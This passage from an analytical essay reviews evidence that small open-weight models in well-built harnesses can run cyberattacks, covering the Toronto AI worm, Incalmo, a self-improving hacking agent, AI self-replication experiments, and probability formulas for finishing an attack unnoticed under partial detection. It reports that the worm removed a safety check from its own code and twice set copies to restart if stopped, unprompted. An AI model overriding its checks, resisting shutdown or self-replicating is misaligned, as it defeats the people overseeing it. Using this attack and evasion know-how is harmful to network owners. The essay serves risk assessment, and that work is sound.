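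*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, running five in the same four harnesses. On TUA-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 52% and 63% depending on the harness, and GPT-6 Astra between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek's model in its best harness therefore scored slightly higher than OpenAI's in its worst. On Terminal-Bench 4, where the tasks are much harder and an agent has up to eight hours for each, DeepSeek's model scored 3% to 10% and GPT-6 Astra 49% to 60%. Even with the best harness for DeepSeek's model and the worst for OpenAI's, the gap was about 39 percentage points.

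The next table shows the real experiments in the same form as the invented ones. The last two rows compare OpenHands with openJiuwen, which is the better harness for both models. Scores are percentages, and the interactions are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Tasks | Models (weaker, stronger) | Weaker model, poorer harness | Weaker model, better harness | Stronger model, poorer harness | Stronger model, better harness | Interaction |
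|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about beliefs | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.5-flash | 49 | 75 | 76 | 87 | −15 |
| Office tasks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 63 | +24 |
| File tasks on a small graphics card | 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters | 17 | 66 | 89 | 97 | −42 |
| TUA-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 63 | 61 | 66 | −1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 8 | 49 | 54 | 0 |

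On Terminal-Bench 4, the better harness raised the scores of both GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5 points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead stayed at 46 points. With other pairs of harnesses, the two models would gain different amounts, but GPT-6 Astra led by at least 42 points in all four harnesses. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't modest in the hardware it needs, since it is far too big for a home computer.

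The best harness also differed between models, and it was not always the richest one. GPT-6 Astra did best on Terminal-Bench 4 in pi, the minimal harness, because the model manages its own commands well. Kimi K3, an earlier model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, did best in openJiuwen, which suits a model that often sends malformed commands. OpenHands shut down 48 of Kimi's runs after the model repeatedly sent the same incomplete edit. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 in pi. The four-cell experiment can therefore give a wrong answer if the "good" harness suits only one of the two models.

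*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a harness helped a modest model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and ran on a single 24-gigabyte GPU. The harness used the model in three roles: summarising what had happened so far, choosing the next action, and correcting the code it had written. On tasks across nine simulated apps, success rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, an improvement of almost two thirds but only about six more tasks out of 168. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had scored 48.8% in the benchmark's original tests. The harness contained no expert knowledge of the tasks, so a better one might well have achieved more.

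Published scores for software-engineering agents suggest that the harness matters less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Within one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

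In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same trend before running the experiment but did not find it. Starace tested five models, each in three harnesses, on questions that required browsing and reading files. On the easier questions, the small Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied most across harnesses, by 23 points. On the harder ones, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from the elaborate harnesses, and its score varied by 28 points. But this reversal depends on leaving out runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, Opus's score varied by 14 points and Haiku's by 20.

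These results may mean that a harness helps most with tasks at the edge of a model's ability. It has little to add when a task is easy for the model, and tidier feedback and a better memory don't help much when the task is far too hard. That would explain why weak models caught up on questions about stories but not on Terminal-Bench 4.

Success rates also leave out cost, which would matter to an attacker with a fixed budget. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models and found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task differed fortyfold.

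*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites two more comparisons in which the model mattered more than the harness. In Rodionov's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, a more capable model or more reasoning often helped more than a change of harness. In Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, and the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the design did.

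Rodionov cautions that every harness in the earlier work already contained procedures specific to those games, so the comparison couldn't show how much those procedures helped. In the new experiments, an agent with a general harness performed worse than one with the specialised harness, even when both used the newer GPT-5.6-sol. The specialised harness held no extra facts about the games, but it restarted lost games automatically instead of leaving that to the model. Adding this procedure alone closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. The general agent's instructions already included the rule about restarting, but the agent did better when a script carried it out. So a harness can still supply something that a strong model lacks, even when improving the model helps more than improving the harness.

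### Improving a hacking agent for $36

Almost none of this evidence concerns attacks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The compute cost less than $36. The hypothetical attacker had no expert advice and no stronger model to consult. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students.

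The agent started with a success rate of 58%. The researchers tried five ways to improve it: more attempts, more steps per attempt, letting the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and letting it redesign its own workflow. Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the success rate by over 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%.

Part of that gain comes from how Wei and colleagues counted successes. The baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, whereas the improved agent gets credit if any of its attempts succeeds. That comparison is fair when an attacker can retry freely, for instance on a copy of a program on their own machine, but not when a login page locks the account after a few failures. They separate these two situations and find larger gains where the agent can start again. They didn't run a frontier model with the same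 improvements, so the experiment can't show whether the modest model was catching up. It does show that an agent can improve a good deal without outside help, at least on puzzles suited to teenagers.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to put harness gains and model gains on one scale. They measure an improvement in equivalent training compute, meaning how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. If a harness lifts a model to the score of one trained with five times the computation, its gain is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. A factor measured on one model and one task may not hold for others, as the interactions in the table suggest.

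### Who wrote the harness?

If an expert or a stronger model wrote the harness, it may be supplying the frontier ability that the model lacks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* raised much the same objection about the small models that AISLE had told where to look.

The experiment by Qian and colleagues supports this objection. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.875 with harnesses written by GPT-5.5, but only 0.681 with harnesses it had written itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 put more reasoning effort into writing harnesses, the average rose from 0.711 to 0.856. The highest score, 0.939, came from a harness that human researchers had designed for this kind of question.

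Even so, GPT-5.4-mini got about half the benefit of GPT-5.5's harnesses by writing its own, and the hacking agent also improved without outside help. So the objection applies to part of the gain, probably the larger part on difficult tasks.

The main reply is that somebody needs to write the harness only once, and then anyone can copy the files. An agent calls its model thousands of times, and the provider can refuse any of those calls. But if a frontier model helped write the harness, cutting off the author's access afterwards doesn't affect the copies. Human experts may also have written the harness without using a frontier model, in which case there was no access to restrict.

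Harnesses are also easy to get. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven coding harnesses, seven of them open source. The smallest has about 100 lines of code, and the paper includes a 90-line example for readers to copy and adapt. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who used an automated process to improve a harness and found that it still worked with models from other families.

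This reply answers the practical question better than the scientific one. If a stronger model worked out the hard parts in advance, it is still wrong to say that a modest model can do the task on its own. But the harm to a victim is the same either way, and a provider can't withdraw the stronger model's work once the files containing it are in circulation.

But a copied harness contains only what its author foresaw, and it may suit the new model badly. OpenCode, a popular harness designed for strong models, scored only 0.112 with the smallest model that Wang and Huang tested. For four of the five models in Li, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The reply is therefore most convincing when an attacker meets the same kinds of weakness repeatedly, as a worm like Guan and colleagues' does. Against an unfamiliar target, someone has to write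 new instructions, or the model has to work out for itself whatever the harness doesn't cover.

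## A harness that supplies knowledge and order: the Toronto worm experiment

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so they stopped spreading once people repaired those flaws. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw whose fix had been available for months. A worm that devised a different attack for each machine would be much harder to stop. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, reported building one that ran on a small model anyone can download.

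In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, told the news agency AFP that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, and that some weaknesses, such as a reused password, are not software bugs.

The experiment is the strongest piece of evidence for premise 1. The agent had to carry out a long series of attacks on varied machines, and the model had to write much of the attack code itself.

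### Knowledge and reasoning

Safety evaluators had mostly dismissed small models as too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues describe the usual failures. A small model forgets a password it found earlier, repeats an attack that has already failed, breaks its own code with syntax errors, or tries to gain administrator rights on a machine it hasn't yet entered.

Guan and colleagues hypothesize that small models reason and decide well enough to be dangerous but lack the necessary knowledge. For example, a small model may correctly infer that a website has a certain kind of flaw, then fail because it can't produce the exact form of the command it needs. A larger model has that detail stored in its parameters. If the harness adds the detail to the prompt at the right moment, the small model can continue. The researchers also think the detail works as a cue that brings out related knowledge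 the model already has.

The hypothesis doesn't cover all the failures on their list, since repeating an attack that has already failed shows poor judgement rather than a lack of knowledge. Their harness corrects for that too, so it supplies order as well as knowledge.

### What the harness does

The harness divides an attack into eight phases, from mapping the network to starting a new copy of the worm. In each phase, it gives the model only the goal, notes and tools for that phase. Ordinary code checks that a phase has succeeded before the next one begins, so the agent can't proceed as if it were inside a machine when it isn't. Each phase also has a limited number of steps. When they run out, the agent moves on or picks another target.

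For each action within a phase, the harness calls the model separately to draft a plan, check the plan against what has already failed, choose the action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several negative judgments in a row, the harness makes the agent try a different theory about the machine's weakness. Guan and colleagues added this rule because the model otherwise kept to hopeless plans. They report that a simpler design, with one set of instructions and free use of the tools, "fails rapidly" because the output of earlier commands crowds out the goal.

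A library of written guidance and a searchable collection of published flaws supply the knowledge the model lacks. The harness adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A memory stores what the agent has found on each machine and returns details such as passwords when they become useful. Ready-made tools handle repetitive jobs such as moving files, and other code condenses long error messages into a short description of the problem. Copies of the worm on different machines share passwords and reserve targets so that two copies don't attack the same one.

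David Lie, a computer security professor at Toronto who did not work on the study, said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the worm "can learn". It learns only by adding to its notes, and the model's parameters do not change.

### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model published in 2025, which they don't name. They compressed it to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and did not train it further. The model was therefore modest by June 2026, although GPUs with that much memory are made for data centres and workstations, not home computers.

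The target was an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small devices such as a camera and a printer. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were published software flaws, and others were common mistakes, such as a default password or a missing permission check. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one attacking machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses and operated for seven days without human help.

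| Stage | Machines per run (average) | Share of the 33 machines | Success rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 82% |
| Took over the machine | 23.1 | 70% | 44% |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The copies went on to make copies of their own, for an average of five generations and a maximum of seven.

The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70.0%. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. A setup mistake made one machine impossible to break into in ten of the runs, and allowing for that raises the correct figure to about 71%. The paper's replication figure, 61.8%, uses all 33 machines. The error is too small to affect the argument.

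The 44% success rate in the last column seems to cover only attempts in which the agent had already found the weakness. The results for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. That is close to the 36% produced by multiplying the 44% by the 82% rate of finding the weakness. Multiplying the success rates of all three stages gives about 32% for a complete attack. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gets about 37% by using takeover rates that count every machine equally. The 44% gives more weight to the hard machines because the worm attacked them more often.

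An average run still reached 62% of the network, because other copies retried where one had failed. Results varied widely by machine. The worm compromised one machine in all 15 attempts, but compromised two others only once each in more than 100 attempts combined.

### What the small model could and couldn't do

Faulty attack code caused two thirds of the failed takeovers. The agent had identified the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, then made a mistake such as misplacing a quotation mark or giving a tool the wrong setting. In another quarter of the failures, it knew what kind of weakness to look for but couldn't locate it on the machine. Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecision limited the worm more than poor strategy did.

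That supports the part of their hypothesis about reasoning, at least when the harness breaks the reasoning into small, supervised steps. It fits less well with the idea that small models mainly lack knowledge, since a model can be given the right information and still write bad code. Guan and colleagues call the model's coding ability the main bottleneck in taking over machines, so a model that wrote better code would probably have taken over more of them with the same harness.

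The clearest test of supplied knowledge involved three machines whose weaknesses became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). For two of the machines, the harness provided a single document with publicly available instructions, and the agent succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. Other people had already found these two weaknesses and written the instructions. Guan and colleagues don't report a run without the document, but both weaknesses were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a small model would have been very unlikely to discover them by itself. One of the two can be exploited unusually reliably, so the success rate may be higher than for a typical new weakness.

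Copying the worm to a new machine mainly involves installing software. The model kept making syntax errors when it tried this, until Guan and colleagues wrote tools that carried out most of the process. With those tools, the worm started a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The model still had to handle problems the tools didn't cover, such as a refused permission or a missing library.

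The agent sometimes dealt with problems nobody had foreseen. On one machine, every software download failed because the researchers had set up security certificates incorrectly. The agent worked out the cause and found another way to get the software. On other machines, new copies failed to start because a safety check wrongly identified them as outside the test network. The agent found the check in its own code, removed it and tried again. Twice it arranged for a copy to restart automatically if anyone stopped it, although it had not been instructed to. The researchers' containment, which the worm could not reach, held throughout. These are isolated episodes, but they show that a modest model can fill some gaps in its harness.

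The averages leave out one run in which the researchers had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm's files. The agent found the passwords and passed them to its copies, and the worm spread much faster than usual. When the researchers stopped the run, they missed one copy, which used the passwords to spread through the network a second time. The model and the harness were the same as in the other runs, so the passwords explain the faster spread.

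### A network with no defenders

All these results come from a network that was easy to attack. Every machine had a weakness, whereas on a real network the worm would have to find vulnerable machines among well-protected ones. No antivirus program or other active defence was running. Every machine could reach every other, and Guan and colleagues say that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm. On at least two machines, the researchers supplied the login the worm first used to get in.

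The worm was also slow, needing about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It was conspicuous because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding. A criminal would probably want to add ways to hide, and the experiment doesn't show whether a small model could use them well.

The missing defences matter because, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, better security has made major worms much harder to produce. The paper also finds that states were behind the recent large attacks, and predicts that many others would attempt them if AI lowered the skill required. The Toronto result suggests that AI has lowered the skill needed to attack neglected networks, but it provides no evidence about well-defended ones.

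The evidence that the worm can run without outside computing power is also weaker than the evidence that it can break into machines. The laboratory didn't have enough GPUs to give each simulated network its own, so in the main runs all the copies used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. In a separate test, the worm was given the administrator password for a machine with a GPU, and in 22 of 32 attempts it installed the model there and started a copy that used it. Neither the main runs nor the separate test required the worm to break into a machine, install its own model there and continue the attack with that model in one sequence.

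Guan and colleagues call such a worm "a present capability". Anthropic was more cautious four months later, saying that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between connected gadgets without human help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). The Toronto worm did reach cameras and printers, but these devices can't run a model, so they relied on GPUs elsewhere for every decision.

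### One model in one harness

In their discussion, Guan and colleagues say their results support the view that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint". Their experiment can't establish this because it tested only a small model in one harness. The comparison requires running both the small model and a frontier model in that harness and in a simple one. They also didn't remove the memory, the guidance or the checks one at a time to see how much each contributed.

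The paper compares takeover rates with and without access to a standard toolkit of ready-made attacks, and they were similar. But that toolkit is a small part of the harness. The remark that a simpler design failed quickly is useful evidence that the harness mattered, though it comes without numbers. The earlier evaluations in which small models did badly used different models and tasks as well as thinner harnesses, so they can't replace the comparisons missing from this experiment.

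The result of 20.4 machines shows that a modest model in the Toronto harness was sufficient for this network, which is enough to support premise 1. It doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model, because it is compatible with very different results for a frontier model in the same harness. If a frontier model had reached 22 machines in a week, the harness would have made up for nearly everything the small model lacked, but if it had reached all 33 in a day, the model would still matter a great deal.

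Others will find it hard to make the missing comparisons because Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name, much of the harness and all of the code to avoid helping criminals. They are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

The harness is also the work of specialists rather than the small model. The paper credits different team members with its memory, its tools, its retrieval of published flaws and its system for coordinating copies. In an AFP interview published by eNCA, Papernot also stressed that a human has to launch the worm, even though it needs nobody afterwards. So the experiment represents a skilled group that builds a weapon and releases it on purpose.

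### Incalmo: the same models with and without a layer

An earlier project made some of the comparisons that the Toronto paper lacks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could break into simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and reach important data or computers. Its system, also called Incalmo, puts a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs written by the researchers carry them out. Other parts of the layer record what the agent has learned and work out which routes through the network are open.

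With the layer, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 networks. It succeeded on only 3 when it typed its own commands, even though a specialist had helped write its instructions. Success here means reaching at least one important target in at least one of five attempts, which is a lenient standard. With the layer, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and reached every target on 9. Without the layer, it reached at most 24% of the targets on any network.

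Singer and colleagues then ran further tests on ten of the networks, this time with several models.

| Setup | Models | Networks with at least one target reached | Networks with every target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the layer | Smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Without the layer | Larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Layer without the five broad tasks | All ten models, large and small | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

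The small models easily beat the large ones when only the small ones had the layer. When all ten models had it, each succeeded on six to nine networks, so the choice of model made a difference of at most three networks. Singer and colleagues conclude that the layer mattered more than the size of the model. Their evidence for this is much stronger than Guan and colleagues' because they varied both.

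The third row shows that the broad tasks were the most important part of the layer. In that test the models kept the record of the network and the map of possible routes, but chose from 19 narrower actions, such as reading a file, and none succeeded on any network. When the models kept the broad tasks but lost the record and the map, each succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full layer.

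So the system relied heavily on the researchers' own programs. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of them with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried, though replacing only one program sometimes made no difference. Conventional code similarly helped GPT-5.4-mini do so well on the story questions by answering most of them. The model still contributed something, because Caldera, an attack tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions but no language model, made little progress on the same networks. But Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

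Results on a flaw that appears in both projects show how much the prepared programs helped. Attackers used the flaw in 2017 to steal personal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Incalmo has a ready-made program for exploiting it, and with Incalmo's layer Haiku 3.5 stole the contents of every database in a replica of Equifax's network. Without the layer, the larger Sonnet 4 in one case tried to write its own attack on the flaw and got it wrong. The Toronto worm took over a machine with this flaw once in 54 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because that machine also required a further step to gain administrator rights, but the result fits the finding that small models fail mostly at writing attack code.

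Incalmo is therefore good evidence that a harness can replace skills its developers have already turned into programs. The Toronto worm is better evidence about a modest model that has to do more itself, and its success rate per attempt was correspondingly low.

Incalmo's small models were also closed, so an attacker couldn't download them. The open-weight models that Singer and colleagues tried, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, produced no meaningful results because they didn't follow instructions and couldn't issue commands correctly. The Toronto experiment suggests that open-weight models had improved enough by 2026 for these failures to matter less. As in Toronto, Incalmo's networks had no defenders, and every flaw was already known.

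Large models have also improved. Sonnet 4 was a leading model in mid-2025, but it could hardly attack a network without the layer. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete an entire simulated intrusion without help. Incalmo's finding that small models with a good harness beat large models without one therefore applies to the models of 2025, and frontier models now depend much less on the layer.

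## Long chains of actions and the reliability they need

In a passage that Clark quotes, Guan and colleagues describe the Toronto worm as fragile in its individual attempts but resilient as a whole. It could fail often because a failed attempt did it almost no harm. Premise 2 of the scaffolding argument is the broader claim that a modest model in a good harness can complete long tasks end to end, with no human finishing any part. In many long tasks, a failure does much more harm than it does in attacking a network with no defenders.

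### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent succeeds at each one with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

p^n.

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that succeeds at 50% finishes about once in a million attempts. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated network with 32 steps. An agent that couldn't retry failed steps would need to succeed at about 98% of them to have an even chance of completing it.

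Long tasks therefore favour strong models. If p is the probability that an agent gets each step right, and p is close to 1, the agent finishes tasks of roughly 0.7/(1 − p) steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles that length. An improvement from 95% to 97.5% per step barely shows on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the tasks a model can finish half the time from about 14 steps to 27.

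### What retries change

If the harness lets the agent repeat a failed step, a failure costs one more attempt instead of the whole task. Each step then takes 1/p attempts on average, and the whole task takes

n/p.

For 20 steps, that is 40 attempts at p = 0.5 and 21 at p = 0.95, so the weaker model needs only about twice as many. Model prices differed by far more than twofold on AISI's simulated networks. If failures have no consequences, the weaker model may well be better value.

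Usually they have some. Let d be the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt and stops the agent. Each attempt can then end in three ways. The agent succeeds, with probability p. It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and tries again. Or it fails and somebody notices, with probability (1 − p)d, and the attack is over. The chance of getting through the step is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of succeeding after one unnoticed failure, after two, and so on:

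p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p + [(1 − p)(1 − d)]²p + … = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The agent has to do this n times, so its chance of finishing the task unnoticed is

[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]^n.

If nobody notices failures (d = 0), this probability equals 1, and any model with some chance of succeeding at each step will finish eventually. The probability returns to p^n if somebody notices every failure (d = 1). The table gives the results for 20 steps.

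| Success per step (p) | Attempts needed if nobody interferes | Finishes unnoticed, d = 0.05 | Finishes unnoticed, d = 0.3 | Finishes unnoticed, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Retries can make up for low reliability only where failure has little consequence. If defenders notice 5% of failures, the weakest agent still gets through 38% of the time, but if they notice 30%, its success rate falls to about 0.5%. The strongest agent still succeeds 73% of the time at that higher detection rate.

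The same formula covers other failures that an agent can't undo, such as locking an account, crashing the server it is attacking or sending money to the wrong place. Defenders may also notice successful steps, but this lowers every agent's chance of completing the attack by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the models compare.

A one-in-190 chance of success is good enough for a thief who can try 10,000 shops, because the thief would expect to break into about 50 of them, provided that an alarm at one shop doesn't warn the others.

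A harness can also shorten the chain, which may help more than retries. Suppose prepared programs like Incalmo's reduce 20 steps to 5. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 0.005 to 0.27. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the programs never fail and that the remaining decisions are no harder than the steps they replace.

The formula makes two assumptions that cause it to overestimate weak models. One is that a second attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail again in the same way, as the Toronto worm's record on its two hardest machines suggests. One such step can block the whole chain, even if the other nineteen are easy.

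The other assumption is that the agent recognises its failures. Wang and Huang's small models often ended a run normally without producing any of the required files. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success doesn't retry, and everything it does afterwards builds on the mistake. The Toronto harness used ordinary code to check each phase, which works when success is easy to define, as when the goal is to get a program running on a new machine. It is harder to write code that checks whether a victim has believed a lie or whether a stolen document is the important one.

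### Copying a model to another machine

Weight replication, in which an agent copies a model's parameters to another machine and runs them there, is a useful test of premise 2. It takes many steps, and researchers can verify the result and keep the task the same while changing the model. But the results depend heavily on how much of the chain the agent has to complete.

In 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had replicated themselves without human help. Some of these systems used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The agents began on a machine they were free to use, which already held the model's parameters. They had to start a second working copy, which mostly meant finding the right files, writing some code and running commands. This took about 30 steps in an earlier version of the experiment.

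METR, a research organisation that tests what models can do on their own, uses a stricter standard called autonomous replication and adaptation. To meet it, an agent must also obtain resources for its copies, including computing power and the money to pay for it, and adapt to obstacles in the outside world. The Fudan agents didn't have to break into or rent a machine, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The Fudan result therefore shows that in 2025 modest models could complete the final part of the chain when failure had no consequences, but it doesn't meet METR's standard.

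AISI took a different approach in 2025 with RepliBench, which tests the components of replication separately. The best of the seven frontier models tested did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example from the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. AISI also cautioned that passing every component wouldn't guarantee success at the whole task. The chances of success multiply, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten at each of ten components completes all ten in a row only 35% of the time.

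### Adding a break-in

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, required agents to break into a new machine before copying themselves to it in its May 2026 experiment, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application, from one of four common classes, and use it to obtain login details. It then had to set up a working model on the machine, along with a copy of its harness and instructions. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported the work as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI. That description is accurate only if replication includes the break-in, because the Fudan agents had copied themselves a year earlier.

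The open-weight models copied their own parameters. Closed models such as Claude can't do this because their parameters stay on the developer's servers. To simulate replication, the researchers had the closed models install one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
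|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6% to 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | About 5% |

The third row is good evidence for the scaffolding claim. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, and did as well as GPT-5.4, one of the leading closed models of the time. Refusals may have lowered GPT-5.4's score, since it also refused many tasks in the office experiment by Li, Choe and colleagues. With strong compression, Qwen3.6-27B would need about 14 gigabytes of memory and fit on a gaming card, though Palisade's result doesn't show how well it would work there.

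The number of parameters was a poor guide to success, because the larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smaller model uses. It also belongs to an earlier generation.

Opus 4.6 was still about two and a half times as likely to succeed as the small Qwen model. If the task consisted of ten equally hard steps, without retries, Opus 4.6's 81% success rate would correspond to 98% per step, the Qwen model's 33% to about 90%, and Opus 4's 5% to 74%. Under that assumption, failing one step in ten instead of one in fifty is enough to make a model fail most of its attempts. Anthropic's models would have gone from failing one step in four to one in fifty in about nine months.

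The advantage of a closed frontier model shrinks after the first copy, because the copy is a Qwen model. Palisade found that a replica could attack a new target and produce further copies. Suppose a chain of three break-ins has to succeed without retries, and the copies are as good as Qwen3.6-27B. If Qwen also runs the first attack, the chance of success is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 4%. If Opus 4.6 runs the first attack, the chance rises only to 9%. If Opus could install itself each time, the chance would be 53%, but Opus would first have to steal its own parameters from Anthropic, and running them would take far better hardware than a typical web server has. An agent that spreads by copying weights therefore depends most on the model it can install, which at present means an open-weight model small enough for the machines it finds.

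The agents achieved these rates under favourable conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the target machines were intentionally vulnerable. The instructions also told the agents to replicate, so the test measured whether they could do it, not whether they would do it unprompted. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried less about an AI escaping control than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. A criminal can also tell an agent to replicate, and may be satisfied with one success in three if failed attempts have no consequences.

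### Eight devices and one model that finished

Anthropic tested a longer chain of actions on weaker hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Nobody could switch off such an agent centrally, because it would need neither a data centre nor an account with a model provider.

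They first showed that such gadgets could run a fairly capable small model by splitting Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the resulting speed as 0.39 tokens a second. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If an attack took 300 calls and the model wrote 200 tokens in each, the television boxes would need nearly two days just to write the text. That is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double.

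A model small enough for a single cheap device is much less reliable. Saxton ran Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed its rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one person's trial of one model, but a mistake like this, which does little damage alone, can ruin a long chain of actions.

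The researchers set up the television boxes themselves. To test whether an agent could do that kind of work, they asked the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists a small Nvidia circuit board, a Mac and a gaming card among the machines. Common difficulties when installing a model on an unfamiliar computer include missing libraries, the wrong drivers and too little memory.

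The main experiment tested the steps in sequence. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planted the worm on one of them. It had to find the other devices, copy its files to them, get a model working there and continue from the new device. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step, and that it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 99%. The smaller models could do many of the steps separately but couldn't complete the sequence.

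GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, instead of copying itself, because it is far too big for a television box. If the worm had depended on the models it installed to continue the attack, it would have relied on a small model, and the small models were the ones that failed. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the gap, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

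### Notes helped and an expert adviser didn't

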